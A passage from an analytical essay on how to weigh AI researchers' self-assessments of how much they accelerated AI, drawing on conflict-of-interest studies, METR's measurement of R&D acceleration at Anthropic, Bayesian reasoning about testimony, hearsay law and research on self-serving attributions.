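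The 13 were volunteers, so they don't show how often researchers admit mistakes. The survey is more useful here because, if many scientists privately doubt their published work, an old self-assessment that its author hasn't withdrawn is weak evidence of what she thinks today. A researcher who once wrote that she had accelerated AI by a few days might now think it was months, or less than she first wrote, and never have said so.

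McDiarmid and colleagues (2021) measured changes of mind more directly in *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies*. They asked psychologists to estimate the size of certain effects before and after large projects repeated the original experiments. The psychologists moved towards the new results about as far as they had predicted, but less than Bayes' rule would require of somebody who fully trusted those results. McDiarmid and colleagues found no evidence that personal investment in an effect made psychologists less willing to update.

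This counts against the idea that anyone with a reputation at stake will cling to a convenient belief. But the psychologists had new data that directly tested the claim, and most had no shares that would lose value if the effect disappeared. The evidence about acceleration is never that direct. If a rival releases a similar model three months after the first company does, one person can take this as proof that the rival was already close behind, and another as proof that it copied the first company. Being willing to update doesn't help much when people can't agree on what the evidence shows.

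### Disclosure and opinions in AI research

Readers of a medical trial can usually find out what its authors have at stake. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, tells authors to disclose their conflicts of interest, including shares and options, and any steps they took to limit the influence of those conflicts. Even in medicine, authors don't always disclose their conflicts. Among the rosiglitazone articles, Wang and colleagues found 90 whose authors had financial ties. Of these, 21 did not disclose the ties, including three that stated there were none.

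AI research has had weaker rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text and speech. Almost 28 percent had at least one author who listed a company affiliation, and by 2024 more than one in three did. Bosten and Kleinberg reported that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. They proposed adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form.

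Bosten and Kleinberg's count can both overstate and understate the problem. They treated every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, even if the paper had nothing to do with the company's products. But they could count only the affiliations that authors listed on the paper, so a professor who owned shares in a start-up but listed only her university would have counted as an academic.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 authors, did not list industry affiliations for five of them. One was a vice president at Meta, and the other four had co-founded companies that AI regulation might affect. The article argued that policymakers should demand strong evidence of risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. A note added to the article in October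 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name the companies.

Casper and colleagues called this a red flag. They were arguing against the article's position, so they had a reason to look for faults, but anyone can check affiliations. The omission left readers without information they needed, but it doesn't show that their companies affected what the five authors wrote. The other 12 authors, for whom Casper and colleagues reported no such ties, made the same argument.

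If companies influence their employees' views, one might expect people in industry to worry less about AI than academics do. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with various statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average answers for four of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
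|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but less dismissive on the other three statements. Only about 16 percent of the respondents, at most 18 people, worked in industry, so differences of about 0.3 could easily be chance. The safety researchers differed far more from the other respondents. Most of them had come through a single fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was also based, and people presumably apply to such a fellowship because they are already worried. The largest difference in this survey therefore looks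 like the result of selection.

Field's categories don't isolate the effect of an employer either. The survey asked people what best described their current work, so a safety researcher at an AI company could have been counted as a safety researcher rather than as an industry researcher. Academics can have industry ties too. Casper and colleagues cite Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) for the finding that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Only 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, so those with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part.

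Field's survey statements concern AI in general and don't cover how far respondents' own work accelerated it. The survey groups people by occupation and gives no figures for shareholdings. None of the other studies described here compares AI researchers' equity with their estimates of how far they accelerated AI, so the link between the two is inferred from other professions and from experiments.

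Bosten and Kleinberg suggested comparing each researcher's publications from before and after they joined a company. Investigators could do the same with forum posts, talks and interviews about how quickly rivals would catch up. These would show what the researchers believed before joining, which is needed to rule out selection, though a change of view could still come from something they learned inside the company.

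## Self-reported and measured speed-ups in AI development

Nobody can check a researcher's estimate of how far she accelerated AI. But many AI researchers also estimate how much faster AI tools make them work, and investigators have tried to measure that directly. Some of the estimates were far off, though a stake in the answer is not always the most likely reason.

### Developers who felt faster

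METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a randomised trial in which software developers worked on real tasks, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. Tasks took 19 percent longer with the tools, but the developers believed that AI was making them faster.

The developers in METR's study thought AI tools had sped them up, but the tools had slowed them down. A financial stake probably doesn't explain this error, since METR paid them by the hour whatever they thought of the tools. Part of the explanation may be that AI-written code can look finished before it is. When METR gave a few of the tasks to an AI agent, the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Developers may notice the time such code saves at first and forget the time they spend fixing it.

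The trial measured the tools of early 2025, which are now badly out of date. METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, but METR (2026) reported in February that many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which can bias the result. For example, if AI sped up half of all developers by 50 percent and the other half by 10 percent, and everyone in the first half refused, the trial would find a speed-up of 10 percent when the true average was 30 percent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

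The new data contained some evidence of a speed-up. After talking to participants, METR thought that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called the data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The 19 percent slowdown therefore doesn't show how current tools affect developers' speed, but it is still a good reason to doubt people's impressions of their own speed.

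AI companies still collect staff's impressions of their own productivity. Anthropic reported a survey in which staff said that its Mythos model made them about four times as productive. In response, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked how the question was worded and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026), discussing its own survey on AI use, called surveys flawed but useful, and considered their worst problem to be that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

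### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of its own models. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and METR interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

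METR mainly measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many sets of test tasks into one score. The scores of successive Anthropic models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

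The true uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers only the error in each model's score. According to Brinsa, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty was assumed to be distributed, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The result also depends on the earlier period, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company's normal pace was 25 percent higher than in that period, its recent progress is only about 1.5 times normal (1.9/1.25).

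Using the index and other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi wrote that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, their conclusion probably didn't come from looking for one.

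METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Even people inside the company therefore find it hard to divide the credit for its recent progress, and doing so for several years of progress across the whole field is harder.

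Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the roughly 100-page report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR wrote that the public therefore has to "rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal".

METR has stakes too. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In October, while the assessment was under way, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems for a separate project, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may not want to offend companies it depends on for access. But it also studies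 the dangers of rapid AI progress, so finding a large acceleration makes its work look more important.

### Twelve times as productive, 1.9 times as fast

Anthropic's staff also gave their own estimates in informal Slack polls, voting with emoji. Those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5.

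The staff's figure of 12 and METR's figure of 1.9 have different baselines, so the gap between them does not show that the staff exaggerated sixfold. The staff were comparing their work today with the same work done without any AI. METR was comparing the improvement of Anthropic's models with an earlier period, when the staff already had weaker AI tools. If those tools had doubled their productivity, a twelvefold gain over working without AI would be only a sixfold gain over the earlier period.

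Faster staff also don't speed up every part of building a model, because they still have to wait for experiments and training runs. Suppose that, before AI helped, a fraction f of a project's time went on staff work and the rest on waiting. If AI makes the staff k times as fast and the waiting takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If f = 0.52, a value chosen only for illustration, a twelvefold gain in staff productivity makes the project 1.9 times as fast, so both figures could be right. But a sixfold gain would make the project 1.8 times as fast, a threefold gain 1.5 times, and even infinitely fast staff would make it only 2.1 times as fast. If f is anywhere near this value, the staff could have overstated their productivity gain fourfold and the company's pace would still fall within METR's confidence interval. The two figures therefore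 aren't enough to tell whether the staff exaggerated.

AI can also change which work people choose to do. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. If the extra ideas are less promising than the ones people would have tried anyway, the number of experiments will grow faster than the number of useful results. A researcher who counts experiments could then honestly report a much larger gain than one who counts useful results.

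Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Slack users can usually also see how their colleagues voted, which might discourage them from giving a low figure. These reasons to distrust the average apply whether or not the voters own shares.

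Counting what people produce avoids relying on their impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, pointed out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Using standard economic models, he inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

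### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's index scores were already rising faster when it published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document reporting the model's abilities and risks. According to hugobowne's summary in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic at the time attributed the faster growth to advances by human researchers, not to AI. This is compatible with METR's later view that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

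Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster. But it did not yet believe that the research was twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

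The factor in the risk report and the 1.9 in METR's assessment also have different baselines. The risk report compared Anthropic's research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared the company's progress with its earlier progress and included every cause. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without that extra help would have been 1.18. AI's recent contribution would then be a factor of about 1.6 (1.9/1.18), not counting the help earlier tools already gave. Someone could therefore accept METR's October figures and still think AI had not quite doubled the speed of research. But METR had seen the underlying evidence and judged that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reported.

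Anthropic gave further figures in later system cards. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. In the card for Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7 times. METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, Infobae reported. The Opus 5.5 figure, as thezvi summarized it, is a lower bound, so it is consistent with a best estimate of 1.9 and does not show that Anthropic's estimate was much lower than METR's.

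| Figure | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | Staff's own productivity, compared with working without AI | The Indian Express |
| 8 times | Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | Kwa |
| Below 2 times | Speed of research, compared with working without AI (public risk report, August) | Benzinga |
| At least 1.5 times | Speed-up given in the Opus 5.5 system card | thezvi |
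| 1.7 times | Speed-up given in the Haiku 5.5 system card | Infobae |
| 1.9 times | Growth in index scores since October 2025, compared with before | thezvi |

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, publicly agreed with much of METR's assessment on the day it was published, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He confirmed that AI was making Anthropic's research faster, but found it "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments.

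### Which figure would Anthropic prefer?

McCandlish owns equity in Anthropic, so he has a conflict of interest when he comments on its pace, but it isn't obvious whether he would gain from a high figure or a low one. When METR published its assessment, the company was planning to go public later that month, KSL reported. Investors might pay more for a company that is improving its products twice as fast as before, particularly if each improvement speeds up the next. A high figure could also cost the company money. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a comment thezvi quoted, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Crossing a threshold can oblige a company to do more safety work and gives lawmakers a reason to intervene.

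METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's August report said "not yet by a factor of 2". The company's private estimate was also below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. A suspicious reader could still cite METR's view and the report's wording as signs that Anthropic was avoiding its commitments, but could also have called the report an advertisement to investors if it had said "about two".

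The same figure can help or hurt Anthropic depending on who reads it. The company reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. An investor could take this as a sign of technical success. Nathan Calvin, who had criticised the company over a leaked draft bill, included it in a list of reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for, which appears in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A large acceleration also supports the argument for slowing the whole industry down that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in September. But it lets critics accuse his company of speeding up while asking others to slow down, as they did after METR's report.

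People inside a company can also want different answers. A safety researcher arguing for more caution might prefer a high figure, while a manager who wants to release the next model without further safeguards might prefer a low one. An engineer who built the coding tools might want a high figure because it reflects well on her work.

A critic can find a motive for almost any figure that Anthropic publishes, much as cognitive dissonance can explain both a high and a low self-assessment. To test the accusation, the critic would have to predict which readers will get higher figures, then compare what each group was told. For example, the critic could predict that Anthropic gives investors higher figures than it gives safety reviewers for the same measure in the same month. If it consistently did, honest error would be a poor explanation.

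### From a company's pace to one person's contribution

These figures describe how much faster people or companies work now, mostly because of AI tools. They don't show how much a particular researcher accelerated AI, which depends on how much later those tools would have arrived if that person had taken a different job. For example, METR could attribute 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI without deciding who deserves credit for the AI.

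The present speed-up affects estimates of how much past work accelerated AI. Suppose a researcher's work once put the field 15 days ahead. If the field now moves twice as fast for reasons unrelated to how capable AI is, such as more money, the same progress takes half the time and the lead shrinks to 7.5 days. But if progress is faster because AI systems have become capable enough to help with research, her work also made that help arrive 15 days sooner. Every later level of capability then also arrives 15 days sooner, unless rivals catch up. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which supports the second case, at least at Anthropic. A researcher who assumes that faster progress has made her early contribution irrelevant may therefore be underestimating it.

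Anthropic has some records that could help a researcher estimate her share of the company's progress while relying less on memory. The data it showed METR included headcount and "attribution of progress to specific staff", according to the list quoted by thezvi. She could not tell from such records whether a colleague would have done the same work in her place, or how soon another laboratory would have caught up.

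## When an admitted cost makes a self-assessment more credible

Company records can't show whether somebody else would have done a researcher's work, so for that part of her estimate, readers depend on what she tells them, which may be testimony or argument. "I knew the field well, and other groups were close" is testimony, because readers have to trust her judgment. "Another group published the same method two months after us" is an argument that anyone can check by finding the paper. If she owns $10 million of shares, her testimony deserves less weight, but readers can still check the date on the other group's paper.

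Her stake can still affect which arguments she presents. She might cite the other group's paper but leave out that the group had worked from an early draft of hers and might have taken years without it. A reader who checked only the paper's date would miss this. Her stake is therefore a reason to look for evidence she left out, but not to reject evidence that turns out to be correct.

People can judge arguments separately from the person making them, at least when they have a reason to pay attention. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people a message from a likable or an unlikable speaker, with either two arguments or six. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability didn't affect them. But more arguments don't necessarily make a better case, and a researcher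 who has thought about her own case for years can easily supply many.

Readers who do discount testimony may later stop. Hovland and Weiss (1951) found in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* that people at first discounted material from untrustworthy sources, but later tended to separate it from its source and became less sceptical of it. Someone who sensibly doubts a shareholder's estimate of "about a week" today may repeat it next year as a figure they read somewhere.

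### How much an answer should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much weight to give testimony from someone with a stake. Suppose a reader thinks a researcher is equally likely to have accelerated AI a little or a lot, and that the researcher would prefer her effect to be small. If it was small, she says so 95 percent of the time. If it was large, she still says it was small 70 percent of the time, either because she is lying or has persuaded herself. These percentages are only illustrative.

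Imagine 200 such researchers, 100 with a small effect and 100 with a large one. In the first group 95 say "small", and in the second 70 do. Of the 165 people who say "small", 95 are right, or about 58 percent. Of the 35 who say "large", 30 are right, or about 86 percent. A reader who starts at 50 percent therefore learns much more from hearing "large" than from hearing "small".

As with the product reviews earlier, each answer multiplies the reader's odds that it is true by its strength as evidence. That strength is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, for "small" and 0.30/0.05, or 6, for "large". Because 1.4 is close to 1, her "small" is only weak evidence that the effect was small. But a reader who takes it as a sign that the effect was large is making a mistake, unless people in her position say "small" more often when it is false than when it is true.

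If a large effect would suit the speaker, for example because she is raising money for a start-up or once turned down a job at the company, the figures for the two answers swap places, since "small" is now the answer that goes against her interests. When a reader can't tell which answer the speaker would prefer, as with many of the figures Anthropic has published about its own pace, either answer is only weak evidence. The last row of the table assumes that the two preferences are equally likely.

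| Answer the speaker would prefer | After "small", chance that the effect was small | After "large", chance that the effect was large |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 58% | 86% |
| Large | 86% | 58% |
| Reader can't tell | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The 86 percent figure depends heavily on false admissions being rare. If researchers with a small effect said "large" 15 percent of the time instead of 5, the figure would fall to 67 percent. Someone might admit to more than she did because she feels guiltier than the facts warrant, likes to think she mattered, or belongs to a community that admires people who confess.

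A researcher can also truthfully admit that she accelerated AI and still understate by how much. Suppose that her work is equally likely to have brought some capability forward by a week, a month or a year. She says "a month" 10 percent of the time if the truth is a week and 60 percent if it is a month. If the truth is a year, she still says "a month" 50 percent of the time, because it sounds candid and is much easier to accept than a year. After she says "a month", the probabilities are about 8 percent for a week, 50 percent for a month and 42 percent for a year. Her answer makes a week unlikely but does little to distinguish a month from a year, so it is better to read it as a lower limit than as an estimate.

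### What courts do with a confession

American judges generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, includes an exception for statements against interest when the witness is unavailable. The statement has to be one that a reasonable person "would have made only if the person believed it to be true", because it could cause them financial or property losses, damage a legal claim of theirs, or expose them to civil or criminal liability.

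The rule concerns whether the speaker believed her statement, so it doesn't guard against honest error. A researcher who seriously harms her own interests by saying she accelerated AI by a year probably means it, but she may know no more than anyone else about what her rivals would have done. The statement also has to be against her interests when she makes it. If she wrote in 2019 that her method would greatly speed up AI, she may have been advertising it, though the same claim could lose her friends today. Friends and reputation may be most of what an AI researcher stands to lose, but the harms that count in court don't include losing either.

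Even a statement that goes against the speaker's interests can need support. Under the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability needs corroboration before anyone can use it in a criminal case. Since an amendment in December 2024, judges have to consider any evidence that undermines the statement as well as the evidence that supports it.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how much of a confession this exception covers. A deputy sheriff had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a rental car Reginald Harris was driving. Harris told a federal agent that the drugs belonged to Fredel Williamson, and that a Cuban had put them in the car with a note telling him to leave them in a dumpster. When the agent prepared to stage the delivery, Harris said he had lied about the Cuban, the note and the dumpster. He now said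 Williamson had been driving ahead of him in another car and had turned back in time to see the police searching the trunk. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so the agent told the jury what Harris had said.

The Court ruled that the exception covers only the individual remarks that incriminate the speaker, not the whole confession around them. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth", Justice O'Connor wrote, and she thought this worked especially well when the truth was damaging to the speaker. When Harris admitted that he knew about the cocaine, he gave up his only real defence. Naming Williamson as the owner did him little harm and may have helped him, because minor members of a conspiracy often get shorter sentences than its leaders. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to examine his remarks one at a time.

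Readers can go through a self-assessment in the same way. A researcher might write that her method brought useful chatbots forward by half a year, that she regrets this, and that the method brought human-level AI forward by only two days. The two-day estimate excuses her, so it needs its own evidence, however painful it was to admit the half-year.

Justice Ginsburg, joined by three other justices, would have excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with the drugs, so he had little to gain by denying his involvement, and his confession made his own part look small. On this view, an admission harms the speaker only to the extent that it changes what people would otherwise have believed. Almost everyone who follows AI already knows that RLHF helped make ChatGPT useful, so a researcher who helped develop RLHF loses very little by admitting that it did.

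A technical remark can hurt the speaker more than a confession. O'Connor gave the example of a suspect who says he hid a gun in a friend's apartment. That doesn't admit a crime, but it is damaging if it helps the police find the murder weapon. Similarly, suppose a researcher mentions that her team had a method working 18 months before anyone outside the company seemed to be trying it. She hasn't said that she accelerated AI, but she has given readers a reason to doubt that someone else was about to do the work. She may not have noticed that the remark was against her interest, in which case she had no reason to slant it.

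### Admissions that win trust

People trust a speaker more for arguing against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, readers saw a criminal's views on law enforcement. He persuaded few of them when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him, but he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, as Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* also notes. The readers were reasoning much as in the Bayes example. Still, the experiment measured how far he changed their opinions, so it doesn't show that his arguments were correct.

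Writers can easily exploit this reaction. O'Keefe (1999), in *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, pooled experiments that compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which also mention opposing arguments. Two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages if they refuted the opposing arguments, but on average slightly less persuasive if they only mentioned them. Someone who only wants to persuade readers therefore has reason to raise an objection and refute it. A researcher who is trying to be fair will often do the same, so readers can infer little about her motive from an objection and a reply in her essay.

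Trial lawyers have a tactic called "stealing thunder", in which they reveal bad news about their own side before the other side can. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) tested it on students acting as jurors in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*. Some never heard a damaging fact, some heard it from the opposing lawyer, and some heard it first from the side it damaged. The fact did less harm when that side volunteered it, apparently because the jurors then found that side more credible, even though the opponent would have raised the same fact anyway. In a later experiment by Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer pointed it out to the jurors.

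Companies and researchers can also disclose damaging information because they expect someone else to reveal it first. A researcher who expects a critical article on Friday has a good reason to publish a frank post on Thursday. Her post may be completely accurate, but she gave up less by publishing it than readers who don't know about the article would assume.

If readers start rewarding admissions, more people will make them, including people with little to admit. As false admissions become more common, the 86 percent figure will fall. Rewarding admissions would also be unfair to researchers whose effect really was tiny, because they may have nothing damaging to confess, and readers who expect a confession will either distrust them or push them into exaggerating. A checkable argument would help these researchers far more than a show of candour.

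### Companies that blame themselves

The courtroom experiments can't show whether people who admit fault also tend to be right. Company reports are more useful, because later results partly test managers' explanations of earlier ones. In *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?*, Gong, Hao and Wang studied a large sample of annual reports and found that managers of poorly performing companies tend to attribute performance to outside causes. Tsang (2002), in *Self-Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, found the same self-serving pattern in 208 reports from Singapore that an earlier study had found elsewhere. He noted that the earlier data didn't clearly show whether managers were protecting themselves or knew more about their own efforts than about other causes.

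Lee, Peterson and Tiedens (2004) analysed 21 years of letters to shareholders from 14 companies that made drugs, food and drink, or industrial equipment, according to the Business Journal. Companies that blamed poor results on themselves, for example on their managers' bad decisions, had higher share prices a year later.

One explanation is that the admissions were accurate and useful. Managers who know what they did wrong can fix it, and they can reverse a bad decision more easily than a recession. But Lee suggested that taking responsibility makes a company "appear more in control", and investors might pay more for the appearance alone. Share prices depend on what investors think, so we can't easily use them to tell the two explanations apart. There were also only 14 companies, so even with 21 letters from each, a few well-run companies with a frank style could produce much of the pattern.

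Tiedens told CFO that executives find it hard to criticize themselves, and the magazine described those who take the blame in a shareholder letter as rare. If they are rare, they may also be unusual in other ways, such as being more secure in their jobs or better at running companies.

Zhou (2014), in *The Blame Game*, studied the opposite behaviour in about 70,000 transcripts of executives' quarterly earnings calls. A program calculated the percentage of sentences in each call that mentioned the economy or the industry and contained more negative words than positive ones. Zhou then compared companies with high and low percentages, adjusting for how negative the call was overall.

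Shares in the companies that blamed outside causes most did worse afterwards, by up to 7 percent a year. Their earnings in the following quarter also tended to be worse relative to expectations. Earnings are better evidence than share prices that the excuses accompanied real problems, because investors' opinions affect earnings much less directly. Zhou concluded that investors reacted too slowly to bad news when managers blamed outside conditions. Company boards may have accepted the excuses too, since poor returns were less closely linked to executives losing their jobs at the companies that blamed outside causes most.

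Zhou's program couldn't distinguish justified excuses from unjustified ones. His data covered 2003 to 2012, which included the financial crisis, when many executives who blamed the economy were right. He treated the sentences as warning signs, not as proof that any particular executive was biased. An executive who doesn't blame the industry also hasn't necessarily admitted a mistake, so Zhou's results support the value of admissions only indirectly.

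An experiment described by Emory University (2004) suggests that excuses work when they are plausible. The accounting researcher Molly Mercer and a colleague gave people a company's bad results and an explanation that blamed an earthquake. They told some participants that the earthquake had struck near the company's stores, and others that it had struck far away. People made less pessimistic forecasts when it had struck nearby, because it could then have caused the bad results. Mercer warned that implausible self-serving explanations can backfire.

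The replacement argument also points to outside causes, and it is nearly always plausible because AI has many competing laboratories. Mercer's participants knew where the earthquake had been, but readers of a self-assessment usually don't know how close the rivals were, so an implausible claim about them is much less likely to backfire.

### Weaknesses listed before the estimate

Admitting a weakness can also improve the judgment of the person who admits it. In *Creating Convergence*, some students listed the weaknesses of their own side after learning their roles and reading the file, but before guessing the judge's award. Among pairs who made lists, the two sides' guesses differed by about $4,700 on average, less than a quarter of the gap among pairs who made no list. Only one of the 23 pairs who made lists failed to settle, compared with about a third of the others.

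The students also read a short warning about self-serving bias, but such warnings hadn't helped by themselves in earlier work, so listing the weaknesses of their own side probably made the difference. It may have worked because people rarely think of those weaknesses unless someone makes them. Babcock and Loewenstein reported in their later review that they had also asked people to write an essay arguing the opponent's case as convincingly as possible, which did not reduce the bias. People may find it easier to dismiss arguments they write for an opponent than weaknesses they find in their own case.

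The students made their lists for themselves and had no reason to impress anyone with them. A published list of caveats is different, because its author may have added it after settling on her number. A list added then could still help readers, but it can't have corrected her judgment. Her caveats deserve more credit if she says she wrote down the strongest reasons for a large effect before she calculated anything, and has a dated draft to show it.

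### Testing an admission

A useful admission is specific. A researcher who writes "My work may have contributed to acceleration in some ways" risks almost nothing, because the statement can't turn out to be wrong. If she instead credits herself with 0.5 percent of four years' progress and admits that the share could be as high as 3 percent, readers can see which input she doubts and by how much, and they can ask her colleagues what they think.

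The admission should also be *large enough to matter*. The lower estimate from the earlier model assumes that others would have supplied half of her contribution and that later catch-up erased half of the rest. On that estimate, a share of 0.5 percent gives about 2 days, and a share of 3 percent gives about 11. Admitting only that the share could be 0.55 percent would have added about four hours. The size of her own loss matters too. A researcher whose friends would think no worse of her at 11 days than at 2 has sacrificed little, though her admission is still useful to anyone doing the calculation.

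Readers can also check whether the admission was new to its audience by searching for what journalists, former colleagues and the company published before it and soon afterwards. New information about how far behind the rivals were would be especially useful, because the replacement argument depends on it. But confidentiality agreements may prevent a researcher from publishing what she knows about unreleased work, so the absence of such details isn't evidence that she is hiding something embarrassing.

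Finally, the researcher's conclusion should reflect the cost she admits. Suppose she estimates that she accelerated AI by 4 days, but admits a 20 percent chance that no rival was close, in which case it was 60 days. Her average estimate is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 60, or about 15 days. If she still concludes "about four days", she has reported the most likely figure but left out most of the expected acceleration.

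## Predictions that could fail, disclosure and outside checks

A researcher who writes that she accelerated AI "slightly" could mean by a day or by half a year, and she could shift from one meaning to the other without noticing that she had changed her estimate.

Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested whether vagueness helps people deceive themselves. In four experiments, they asked participants to track dots as quickly as they could. They told some that going fast was a sign of above-average intelligence, and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. A speed chosen on purpose is no evidence of intelligence, so to take comfort from it, participants had to treat it as something they had merely observed about themselves. They deceived themselves in this way only when the feedback on their performance used vague terms, not when it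 gave precise values.

The participants got their precise information from the experimenters. A researcher who replaces "slightly" with "nine days" has received no feedback, and she may have adjusted her inputs until she liked the answer. Writing the number down mainly keeps her from quietly changing it later, say to ninety days. To limit the bias in the number itself, she needs precise evidence, such as the dates of rivals' first experiments.

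### Paying for the right answer

Political scientists have used payments to find out whether people believe the convenient things they say in surveys. In 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president, Prior, Sood and Khanna asked Americans about facts such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt (*You Cannot be Serious*, 2015). They called an error congenial if it suited the person's party. Without payment, 39.6 percent of partisans' answers were congenial errors and 28.1 percent were uncongenial ones, a gap of 11.5 points. When people could earn $1 or $2 for each correct answer, the gap fell to 6.1 points.

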